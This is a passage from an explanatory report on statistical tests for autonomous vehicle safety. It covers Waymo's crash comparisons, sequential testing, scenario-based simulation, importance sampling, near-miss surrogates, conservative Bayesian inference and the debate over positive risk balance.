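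At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take about seven weeks to reach the 6.3 expected serious crashes that the exact test requires. Reaching the same number of expected deaths at the RAND rate would take nearly three years, and the company would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

Waymo pools the miles driven by different versions of its system. It argues that separating them would reduce statistical power, that most of the miles are recent anyway, and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' systems when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Those are good reasons to pool for estimating how the service has affected safety so far, but they don't justify using the pooled figure to decide whether the current software may stay on the road.

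Suppose an old version had 2 serious crashes in 200 million miles, and a new one has had 4 in its first 20 million. Human drivers would have about 42 crashes over the first distance and 4 over the second. Pooling the two versions gives 6 crashes against 46 expected, an apparent reduction of 87 per cent, even though the new version has done no better than human drivers. A criterion could use the pooled record for deaths and require each major version to pass separately on more common harms.

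The rule for including cities should also be set in advance. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), the company left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its combined result that September because it had driven too few miles there. It also replaced a combined figure for Phoenix and San Francisco with one for all locations that had enough data. Leaving out Atlanta didn't make the result look better, since the company had reported no crashes there. But an operator that could choose when to add a new city might wait for a good month, so the criterion should set a mileage threshold and, once a city reaches it, include all of that city's results from the first mile.

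### Crashes that share a cause

Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet may run the same faulty code. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems because a car on a faster road might slow down for an impassable flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) warns that entering such water can cause loss of control. A single storm could trigger this defect in many cars within an hour.

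When deaths come in groups, each one adds less information. If a fleet's deaths always happened in groups of three because a defect affected several cars at once, a given death rate would mean only a third as many fatal episodes, so the fleet would be more likely to cover a long distance without one. It would need about 824 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to provide the same assurance.

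Extra miles may not help if they never include the dangerous condition. Any number of miles driven only in dry months provides no evidence about how the fleet handles flooding. The tester can report how many miles the fleet drove in heavy rain or at night. When estimating uncertainty, the tester can also count crashes with a common cause as one episode, but every crash should still count toward the crash rate because each one harms people.

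### Looking at the record more than once

Waymo has updated its results for the periods ending in December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. Publishing regularly is good practice, but a pass/fail test has to account for the repeated updates. If a regulator applies a 5 per cent test at every update and stops at the first pass, a fleet that is no better than human drivers gets several chances to pass by luck.

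Repeated testing raises the chance of wrongly passing a fleet. Using the exact limits for deaths, a regulator could pass a fleet if it had no deaths after 275 million miles, at most one after 435 million, or at most two after 578 million. Each test alone would wrongly pass a fleet with the human death rate 5 per cent of the time, but the three together would pass it 9.4 per cent of the time. With unlimited further tests, such a fleet would eventually pass.

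Choosing the date of a single test in advance solves the problem of repeated testing. Waymo says it runs an evaluation only when an earlier power analysis indicates that it might detect a significant result, which limits its freedom to pick a favourable moment. Its reduction in serious crashes is also far too large for repeated testing to explain. The danger is greater for a fleet that is only slightly better than human drivers, or whose operator publishes results only when they look good.

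### Errors in the baseline

More miles reduce the effect of luck, but they can't correct a wrong human crash rate. They make the wrong answer look more certain.

Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers, but the tester's baseline overstates the human crash rate by 20 per cent. Over a short distance, the fleet has 20 crashes and the baseline predicts 24. If the baseline were correct, a count of 20 or fewer would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the fleet doesn't pass. After ten times the distance, the fleet has 200 crashes and the baseline predicts 240. The chance of a count that low is now under 1 per cent, so the tester wrongly concludes, with great confidence, that the fleet is safer.

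To keep their estimates as low as possible, Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known. They acknowledged that it is uncertain because one year's figures only estimate the underlying rate, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and human driving changes. American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design. Allowing for this uncertainty would increase all of RAND's distances for comparisons with human drivers.

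A tester can calculate how large an error in the human baseline would change the result. For Waymo's serious crashes, the upper limit of the interval was 8.8 crashes, and the baseline predicted 58. The baseline would have to be about 6.6 times too high before the interval included the human rate. If a fleet's upper limit were 50 against the same baseline, a baseline 16 per cent too high would be enough. Better human data would then help more than another year of driving.

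### A sequential test after release

A regulator watching a fleet in service wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without waiting for a fixed mileage. A sequential test allows this because its limits account for continuous checking. The standard version, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, compares how well two possible crash rates fit the record so far.

Suppose the regulator compares a fleet that is as dangerous as human drivers with one that has 80 per cent fewer serious crashes. Let *E* be the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers over the fleet's miles so far, and *x* the number the fleet has had. Under the Poisson model, the likelihood of the record for the safer fleet, divided by its likelihood for the more dangerous one, is e^(0.8E) × 0.2^x. Taking the logarithm turns this into a running score:

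S = 0.8 × E − 1.61 × x.

The score rises by 0.8 for every crash that human drivers would have had and falls by 1.61 for every crash that the fleet has. The regulator sets two limits:

- If *S* reaches +3.0, the record is 20 times as likely for the safer fleet, and the fleet passes.
- If *S* reaches −3.0, the record is 20 times as likely for the more dangerous fleet, and the regulator suspends the service.

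While the likelihood ratio is between the two limits, the fleet keeps driving under its existing size cap. If the fleet is as dangerous as human drivers, the ratio's average value stays at 1 however long the test runs. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, even if the regulator checks after every mile. By the same reasoning, a fleet with 80 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers has at most a 5 per cent chance of being suspended.

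In the following imaginary run, each fleet drives 5 million miles a month on roads where human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, so *E* rises by 1 each month.

| Month | *E* | Fleet A's crashes so far | Fleet A's score | Fleet B's crashes so far | Fleet B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.0 | 2 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | −2.4 |
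| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 | −3.2, suspended |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.4 | | |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 3.2, passes | | |

Fleet A passes after 30 million miles with one crash. The regulator suspends Fleet B after 20 million miles, although its record exactly matches that of human drivers. Suspending Fleet B is right if the law requires a large improvement over human drivers, but wrong if it requires only parity. Even a fleet with 40 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers is more likely to be suspended than passed, because a fleet's score tends to rise only if its crash rate is less than about half the human rate.

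A regulator who wants only to catch fleets that are worse than human drivers should instead treat the human crash rate as acceptable and twice that rate as unacceptable. The score is then *S* = *E* − 0.69 × *x*, with the same limits. A fleet that matches human drivers will usually pass, after roughly the mileage over which human drivers would be expected to have 10 crashes. With either pair of rates, the score can stay between the limits for a long time if the fleet's crash rate is close to the one at which the score, on average, neither rises nor falls. The rule therefore needs a maximum mileage and a decision for fleets that reach it.

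With continuous checking, a fleet that has no crashes must drive farther to pass than it would in a test at a fixed distance. Under the first pair of rates, it must drive the distance over which human drivers would be expected to have 3.7 crashes, compared with 3.0 in the fixed-distance test. At the RAND rate for deaths, that means 344 million miles instead of 275 million.

The regulator also has to decide what happens after a system passes. Waymo's published figures implied 3 serious crashes by March 2026, compared with 50 expected from human drivers, and 3 compared with 58 by June. The June record gives a score of about 42. If the regulator kept adding to that score and new software then drove only as well as people do, the score wouldn't fall to −3.0 until the cars had covered enough miles for human drivers to have about 55 more serious crashes. At Waymo's baseline, that is more than 250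 million miles.

Resetting the score to zero after each pass and each major software release would make the test sensitive again. But every reset brings another chance, of up to 5 per cent, of suspending a good fleet by mistake. The regulator could reduce the harm from such mistakes by immediately investigating and shrinking the fleet when the score reaches the lower limit, and suspending the whole fleet only if investigators find a fault or the score keeps falling.

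The test works only if the regulator receives crash and mileage data as the miles accumulate, so the permit should require both every month. The regulator could also count any crash with a pending injury report as serious until the report arrives, so that a delay can't help a fleet pass.

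## Estimating risk before enough miles have been driven

A developer can support a release decision before its vehicles have a useful crash record by simulating dangerous situations and adding up their risks, counting near misses instead of crashes, or treating confidence in the engineering as part of the evidence. Each method can reduce the miles needed but relies on assumptions that only later driving can confirm.

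### Adding up risk scenario by scenario

A scenario is a type of situation on the road, such as another car cutting in. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe how testers can build an estimate of total risk from scenarios:

injury crashes per million miles = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per million miles × chance of a crash × chance that a crash injures someone).

The frequencies come from recordings of ordinary traffic, and the chances of a crash come from simulation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) estimates the chance of injury from accident statistics supplemented by crash simulations.

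In the following imaginary example, the regulator allows one injury crash per million miles.

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash | Chance of injury in a crash | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 1,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Another car cuts in | 500 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.15 |
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 50 | 1% | 80% | 0.40 |
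| Total | | | | 0.75 |

The system passes. But suppose the developer forgot to include oncoming cars that turn across the vehicle's path. If this happens 10 times per million miles, with a 5 per cent chance of a crash each time and a 60 per cent chance of injury in each crash, it adds 0.30 injury crashes per million miles. The total rises to 1.05, and the system fails.

A wrong number can have the same effect as a missing scenario. If the true chance of hitting the pedestrian is 2 per cent instead of 1, the total rises to 1.15. Doubling the chance of a crash when the car ahead brakes raises the total only to 0.95, which still passes. Pedestrians make up 3 per cent of the encounters in the table but more than half of the risk, so a reviewer should examine that row most closely.

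The frequencies are also less certain than they seem, because they depend partly on how the system drives. Other drivers are more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves long gaps, for instance. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) raises this objection to a case study by de Gelder and colleagues, who took their frequencies from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route. If the imaginary system met twice as many cut-ins as human drivers do, its total would be 0.90.

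Engineers can work backwards from an injury budget to a requirement for one behaviour, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* does. Suppose the budget for pedestrians is 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, and the vehicle has 50 pedestrian encounters in that distance. If half of all failures to brake lead to a collision, and 80 per cent of collisions cause injury, the system may fail to brake in at most 0.2 / (50 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 1 per cent of encounters.

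The limit can apply to the total or to each scenario. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* sets a tolerable rate for each level of severity and applies it to every scenario separately. A good result in one scenario then can't offset a bad one in another, but whether the system passes depends on how finely someone divides the scenarios. With a limit of 0.35 per scenario, the imaginary system fails on pedestrians. If the developer splits that row evenly into day and night, each half has 0.20 and passes. A limit on the total prevents this because splitting a row doesn't change the sum.

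### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

Even in simulation, crashes can be too rare to count efficiently. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous, and the ADS crashes in a tenth of the dangerous ones and in none of the others. It then crashes, on average, once in 100,000 cut-ins. An engineer who simulated dangerous cut-ins only as often as they occur in traffic would need about 5 million runs to see 50 crashes.

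Importance sampling gets the same information from far fewer runs by simulating dangerous cases more often and then correcting for having done so:

1. The engineer simulates 1,000 cut-ins, makes 500 of them dangerous and sees 50 crashes.
2. Dangerous cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in this simulation as in traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.
3. The weighted total is 50 / 5,000 = 0.01 crashes in 1,000 runs, or 1 in 100,000.

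If a case *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in traffic and *q*(*x*) in the simulation, a crash in that case gets the weight *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*). The estimated chance of a crash is the sum of these weights divided by the number of simulated runs.

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied the method to a simulated automated vehicle that had to respond to unsafe cut-ins. They based the cut-ins on recorded human driving but made risky ones more common. This sped up the test by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000, so 1,000 simulated miles presented the challenges of 2 million to 20 million miles of ordinary driving.

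Researchers at the University of Michigan used importance sampling in a simulation of a whole traffic environment, with junctions, roundabouts and many other cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports about 3,500 trips by Autoware.Universe, the open-source driving software that the researchers also tested one competency at a time. They estimated that it crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The trips also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout. It occurred only when another car was in a particular position, so a tester working from a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers have since fixed it.

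An earlier assessment with the same traffic simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware.Universe, about 2,000 times the human rate. The later test estimated about 1,000 times. Most of that difference came from the human baseline, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier assessment and 3.00 in the later one. The software's own estimated crash rate was 38 per cent higher in the earlier assessment. Autoware.Universe fails by a wide margin either way, but a 38 per cent difference could decide the result for a system close to the limit.

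The result also depends on what the engineer assumes about traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the engineer believes, the estimate will be a third of the true risk, no matter how many simulations the engineer runs. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) begins its derivation by treating the real-world distribution as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it from driving data.

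Engineers can also choose the wrong cases to simulate more often. Betschinske and colleagues call making this choice the main challenge of importance sampling when a scenario has many variables. If an engineer doesn't realise that low sun confuses the cameras, the simulation will seldom include it, and the estimated risk will usually be too low.

Engineers can also use similar techniques just to find faults. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two methods that found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system when ordinary random simulation found none. Such a search helps engineers repair the system, but they can't calculate a crash rate from the number of failures unless they also know how often each case occurs on the road.

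### Near misses and hard braking

Evaluators can also learn from fewer miles by counting events more common than crashes, such as near misses and short gaps between vehicles. Traffic researchers have done this for decades. A substitute measure is useful only if it predicts the harm the criterion is meant to limit.

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, tested hard braking as a substitute for crashes. They cite two conditions for a valid substitute, which are that it should have similar causes to crashes and that its frequency should be strongly correlated with crash frequency. They compared braking records from cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on roads in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did.

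The study tested the second condition. After allowing for road type, ramps and the number of lanes, stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the relationship was much stronger in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). If these coefficients are based on natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking goes with about 17 per cent more crashes in Virginia and about 1 per cent more in California. A formula fitted in one state would therefore predict crashes poorly in the other.

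These results show that hard braking can help identify dangerous roads, but a driving system that brakes hard more often isn't necessarily more dangerous, since it may be reacting well to other people's mistakes. The study counted all police-reported crashes, so the link to injuries needs a separate test. To validate a measure for driverless cars, researchers would have to follow several fleets or software versions and check whether those with fewer near misses later injured fewer people. They would then have to check whether the relationship holds for other fleets.

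The ratio of near misses to injury crashes among human drivers may not hold for driverless cars. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 near misses and 2 injury crashes per million miles, or one injury crash for every 500 near misses. At that ratio, a driverless fleet with 250 near misses per million miles would have 0.5 injury crashes. But if the fleet's typical failure is not detecting an obstacle at all, the car won't brake or swerve, and a recorder triggered by sudden manoeuvres will register nothing before the crash. If the fleet has one injury crash for every 50 near misses, it will have 5 injury crashes per million miles, more than human drivers. The ratio can also overestimate injuries, because a car that brakes hard for plastic bags may have many recorded near misses but few injuries.

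Even among human drivers, near misses involve a different mix of situations from crashes. Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, compared American crash records with more than 34 million miles of recorded everyday driving. Turns at intersections accounted for 12.7 per cent of near misses, 27.3 per cent of vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes and 13.3 per cent of vehicles in fatal ones. The sources define a turn slightly differently, but a tester who ranked situations by their share of near misses would probably give turning too little weight when estimating injury risk.

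Disengagements, in which a test vehicle hands control to its human supervisor or the supervisor takes over, are a particularly poor substitute. Zhao and colleagues point out in their paper on operational testing that supervisors sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. As the software improves, supervisors may trust it more and become less likely to intervene when they should. A company judged on its disengagement rate also has an incentive to reduce interventions instead of danger.

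Extreme value analysis uses more of the information in near misses. A statistician records how close each encounter came to a collision, fits a curve to the closest ones and extends it to the point of contact. Betschinske and colleagues describe earlier studies whose predictions agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than counting crashes would. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also assumes that an ADS's collisions are extreme versions of its close calls, which may be false if the ADS crashes into things it never detected.

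### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine road miles with earlier evidence. The assessor states a prior, which is a judgement about the system before the test, and updates it with the results. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and few people could justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only part of the prior and makes the least favourable assumption about the rest.

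In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90 per cent confident before road testing that a vehicle's death rate is at most a hundredth of that of human drivers. This confidence might come from a simple backup system that can stop the vehicle safely and that engineers can check by conventional methods. The assessor says nothing about the remaining 10 per cent, so the method treats it as the probability that the vehicle is slightly worse than human drivers.

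Let *h* be the human rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *g* the engineering goal, a hundredth of that. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers is

0.9 × e^(−gn) / (0.9 × e^(−gn) + 0.1 × e^(−hn)).

This reaches 95 per cent after 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the zero-event rule. The next table applies the same formula to other priors. The figures for 10 and 90 per cent appear in the paper.

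| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Death-free miles needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the main objection to the method, which is that the result depends mostly on the prior. An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence doesn't need any test miles. Even in the published example, 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90 to 95 per cent, and the initial 90 per cent comes from engineering judgement.

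A single death greatly increases the number of miles required. For a limit 62 per cent below the human rate, the paper finds that the vehicle would need about 3.9 billion miles if one death occurred. For the human rate itself, the same formula gives about 1.6 billion miles, more than 20 times the original 69 million.

The increase is so large because the prior also includes a floor, the lowest death rate that the assessor considers possible. The example sets it at one death per million billion miles, to allow for hardware failures that no software could prevent. A vehicle that safe would almost never kill anyone, so under the method's least favourable assumption, a death is strong evidence against the vehicle having met its goal. Nobody can measure the floor on the road, but raising it to a thousandth of the human rate would cut the requirement from 1.6 billion miles to about 700 million.

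An assessor can also use the method to give partial credit for evidence from another place. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to a second. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the vehicle will be no more dangerous there, the vehicle needs about 19 million more death-free miles in the new city. At 80 per cent confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required, because the strong engineering prior applied only to the first city.

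*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The vehicle's software stays the same in the example, and the paper leaves software updates for future work.

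The method's results are only as reliable as the records it uses. A log may record that a car's safety monitor made four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, but not whether they were false alarms or missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such incomplete data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

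Supporters of conservative Bayesian inference can reply that every release decision involves judgement and that stating a prior lets others challenge it, but this helps only if evidence supports the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults in long service, but driverless cars have few such predecessors. A regulator could ask for the evidence behind the prior, recalculate the result with a much weaker prior, and check that the developer hasn't used the same simulations both to justify the prior and as separate proof of safety.

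### The 2025 review of ways to reduce test driving

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving needed to prove that a vehicle's residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, is acceptable. They used their own judgement to rate each approach on whether the reduction in driving can be calculated, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing before engineers can use it, and how much access it needs to the system's internal workings. Every approach had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace road testing.

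One of the better-rated approaches counts a hazardous behaviour instead of the harm it causes. Suppose an emergency braking system may cause at most one rear-end collision per million kilometres, and one needless braking event in ten causes such a collision. The system may then brake needlessly ten times per million kilometres. A test that allows no needless braking would have to cover 300,000 kilometres, compared with 3 million if every such event were treated as a collision. This reduction depends on the one-in-ten figure, which could be wrong for a system that brakes harder or in heavier traffic.

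The review is more cautious about priors. It recommends treating all possible failure rates as equally likely until experts agree on a standard way to include earlier knowledge. With that prior, the Bayesian calculation saves no miles compared with the ordinary test.

Developers routinely replay recorded sensor data through new software, which can save them from repeating a long road test. But the recordings may no longer be valid if they change a sensor or move it to another part of the car. Developers who use simulation also need recordings of real traffic, to show that their scenarios cover what happens on the road.

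### Checks a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask the developer to run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track, with the largest acceptable difference in results set beforehand. If the simulated sensors detect a pedestrian just 0.2 seconds earlier than the real ones, a simulated car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour gets an extra 2.2 metres to stop. Op den Camp and de Gelder want validation to cover the scenario database, the methods for choosing tests and the track equipment as well as the simulator.

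The Michigan researchers checked their simulated traffic against crash records. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real Michigan data, and the mix of crash types was similar. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic was realistically dangerous. But the researchers gave the driving software the exact positions of surrounding objects, so the test couldn't detect failures of the cameras or other sensors. A developer who does the same would need separate evidence about how often its sensors miss objects.

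The reviewer should also ask how much driving the developer recorded to compile its list of scenarios. A scenario that happens once per million miles has a 5 per cent chance of being absent from 3 million miles of recordings. If there are 20 such scenarios, the developer should expect to have missed one. It will have seen most of the others too few times to estimate their frequency well. Betschinske and colleagues found several ways to measure coverage but no published threshold for sufficient coverage. They also note that a system may behave safely at two tested speeds and fail at one in between, so testing only the ends of a range isn't enough.

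Once the vehicles are in service, the reviewer can compare the prediction with their record on the road. ISO 21448 already requires developers to monitor vehicles in the field and to check whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. The comparison is most useful when it covers each scenario as well as the total. Here the imaginary system from the first table has driven 10 million miles.

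| Scenario | Injury crashes predicted | Injury crashes observed |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 2.0 | 2 |
| Another car cuts in | 1.5 | 2 |
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 4.0 | 4 |
| Oncoming car turns across | Not on the list | 6 |
| Total | 7.5 | 14 |

If the prediction were right, the chance of 14 or more injury crashes would be about 2 per cent. The breakdown shows that the estimates for the listed scenarios were reasonable but that the developer had left out a scenario. The regulator should require the developer to submit the full prediction before release, because afterwards the developer could easily adjust the frequencies to fit the crashes. The regulator has little reason to rely on the developer's prediction for the next software version until the developer has explained the gap and corrected its list.

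## The dispute over positive risk balance

Positive risk balance requires fewer total injuries with an automated fleet than with human drivers, whether the totals come from predictions or crash counts. Supporters value this as a direct test of whether the technology prevents harm. Critics agree that the total should fall, but argue that a fleet can pass this test and still be unacceptable because of whom it hurts or how it drives.

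### From an ethics rule to one option in a standard

The phrase "positive risk balance" became prominent through the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. A former constitutional court judge chaired it, and its members included a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under Rule 2 of its twenty rules, licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it is expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Rule 3 allows risks that technology can't yet remove, provided the balance of risks is fundamentally positive.

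The commission never treated a lower total of harm as enough. Rule 2 begins by putting the protection of individuals above utilitarian considerations, and under rule 5, vehicles should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The commission also thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims in an unavoidable crash could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. By the same reasoning, a fleet that made passengers safer and pedestrians less safe would need further justification.

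Summaries dropped some of the commission's caution. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, listed as a key finding that automated driving is "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. In rule 6, the commission wrote only that introducing such systems may be ethically mandated.

Two years later, eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, made positive risk balance the overall goal of a joint paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving*. Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) compared automated vehicles with the average human driver in the same operational design domain. They thought a slightly negative balance might be acceptable in rare scenarios if the balance across all situations stayed positive. The paper was not binding, and each company reserved the right to use other standards.

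| Document | Status | Place of positive risk balance |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules (2017) | Advice to the government | A condition for licensing, alongside other rules |
| *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019) | Non-binding industry paper | The overall goal |
| ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | Technical report, for information only | A goal to demonstrate through design and testing |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Voluntary technical specification | One example of a way to set acceptance criteria |
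| UL 4600 (third edition 2023) | Voluntary American standard | One possible argument in a safety case |

ISO/TR 4804 incorporated much of the industry paper. At about the same time, slides from a 2020 workshop held by SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme, showed a possible requirement for a "neutral or positive risk balance". It was in square brackets, which drafters of regulations normally put around wording they haven't agreed on.

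ISO/TS 5083 replaced the technical report in April 2025. A draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), lists added objectives and requirements among the main changes. The published specification, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), has requirements and recommendations for defining risk acceptance criteria. Its example solutions include both a "quantitative risk balance" and absence of unreasonable risk, so a developer can follow the specification without adopting a risk balance. ISO also exempts systems that were in operation or under development before publication, including the driving systems Waymo already had on the road.

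UL 4600 is based on a safety case, in which the developer has to address long lists of hazards and common mistakes. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate. A developer could use positive risk balance as part of the argument, but would still have to address known hazards even if the predicted total risk were lower. Philip Koopman, one of the main critics of relying on total risk, originated the standard, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International.

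### BMW's method

Positive risk balance appeals to engineers because crash records already supply the human half of the comparison. A lower total also means fewer people hurt, which isn't true of every measure of good driving, and simulation can provide an estimate before the car goes on sale. In *Positive risk balance* (2022), Kauffmann, Fahrenkrog and two colleagues, all then working for BMW, developed a procedure based on these advantages.

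They looked for a model in other industries and found the closest match in European drug approval. Drug companies also have limited data before launch and have to watch for rare harms afterwards. The procedure they borrowed, PrOACT-URL, has eight steps:

1. **Problem:** describe the system, where it will drive and which crashes it could affect.
2. **Objectives:** require better safety than human driving, with the risks avoided exceeding the risks caused.
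3. **Alternatives:** describe how safe the roads are without the system.
4. **Consequences:** compare the two.
5. **Trade-offs:** weigh the good and bad effects, for instance in a company committee.
6. **Uncertainty:** report the doubts about the data and models at every step.
7. **Risk tolerance:** have the approval authority judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
8. **Linked decisions:** have the authority check for consistency with earlier decisions and consider the precedent.

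The system has to travel further between crashes than human drivers do, measured as annual distance divided by the annual number of crashes. For example, the system could be a car that drives itself on German motorways at up to 130 kilometres per hour. The human baseline includes a crash by a human driver at 180 kilometres per hour, because a car that never exceeds 130 could have prevented it. The baseline also covers every kind of driver and includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

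Cars on German motorways covered 591 million kilometres per fatal crash in 2015 and 782 million in 2019. The five-year average was 706 million. Because the figure varies from year to year, Kauffmann and colleagues set the target two standard deviations above the average:

target = 706 + 2 × 72 = 850 million kilometres per fatal crash.

This corresponds to a fatal-crash rate 17 per cent below the average for human drivers. They add a second safety factor for doubts about the design, such as how well the sensors work. They mention that drug developers use a factor of 10 when data are poor, but do not specify a factor for cars. A factor of 10 for cars would raise the target to 8.5 billion kilometres.

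The formula gives an explicit margin, but the standard deviation is an odd basis for it. The distance between fatal crashes rose in most of those years, so part of the variation is a trend towards safer roads. Compared with 2019 alone, the target is only an 8 per cent reduction. A smaller country would have noisier statistics and therefore a stricter target, even if its roads and the car were the same.

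Crash records can't confirm the result for a long time. Kauffmann and colleagues imagine a manufacturer that sells 5,000 automated cars a year, each driving 5,000 motorway kilometres annually with the system on. After five years, the fleet would have covered about 310 million kilometres. At the average human rate, the expected number of crashes over that distance would be 280, but the expected number of fatal crashes would be less than 0.5.

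They therefore estimate the balance by simulation. They prefer to draw the starting positions and speeds from real traffic data, then let either the automated system or a model of a human driver continue from there. The developer combines the results, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. A developer could instead replay reconstructed crashes, but the German database they discuss covers only the last five seconds before impact, and an automated car might have behaved differently much earlier.

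When BMW engineers applied this approach to a hypothetical motorway system, crashes fell by about 32 per cent overall. Crashes became more likely in a few situations, such as when the driver failed to take over and the car braked to a standstill in its lane. Those situations should be rare, so the balance stayed positive. The method reveals such increases but does not limit their size or whom they may affect.

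### Koopman and Widen's objections

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, call positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. They imagine one fleet of cars that halves total deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. Another cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Both fleets would pass a test based on the number of deaths, but it is hard to imagine a city tolerating either.

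The first fleet shifts risk onto a vulnerable group. Koopman and Widen want no net increase in risk for such groups, and their examples include road workers, children, people with disabilities and people with darker skin. Experts appointed by the European Commission had already taken a similar position in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). Under its first recommendation, no category of road user may face more risk than it would from conventional driving, and this applies separately to each new model or update. Britain's draft principle of improving safety for all also supports this position.

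The second fleet drives negligently. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape blame by pointing to years of safe driving. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want computer drivers held to the same standard of care, with the manufacturer responsible. The analogy fits compensation and punishment well, because both concern a single event. It is less clear that one negligent act should decide whether a whole fleet may operate, since a court that convicts one driver doesn't ban everyone who learned at the same driving school. But cars running the same software are more alike than those drivers, and another car may repeat the mistake.

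Risk can also be concentrated in particular places or situations. A fleet might be safe almost everywhere but repeatedly hit emergency crews at crash scenes. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls such patterns risk hot-spots and warns that publicity about them easily overshadows a good average safety record. A better reason to act on them is that engineers can often fix a pattern cheaply once they have seen it.

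The total can also fall when the computer drives badly, because new safety equipment can offset its mistakes. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Suppose people have 100 crashes in ordinary cars and would have 80 in new cars with automatic emergency braking. If the computer has 90 in the same new cars, it has 10 per cent fewer crashes than people in ordinary cars, but 12.5 per cent more than people would have in the new ones. Buyers would want to know this, although other road users are still safer than before if the new cars would otherwise not have been there.

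Including drunk drivers in the baseline has a similar effect. *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2024) associates 28 per cent of American road deaths with alcohol or other intoxication. If a sober baseline left out all those deaths, the human rate would fall from 100 to about 72. A fleet at 80 would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than the sober one.

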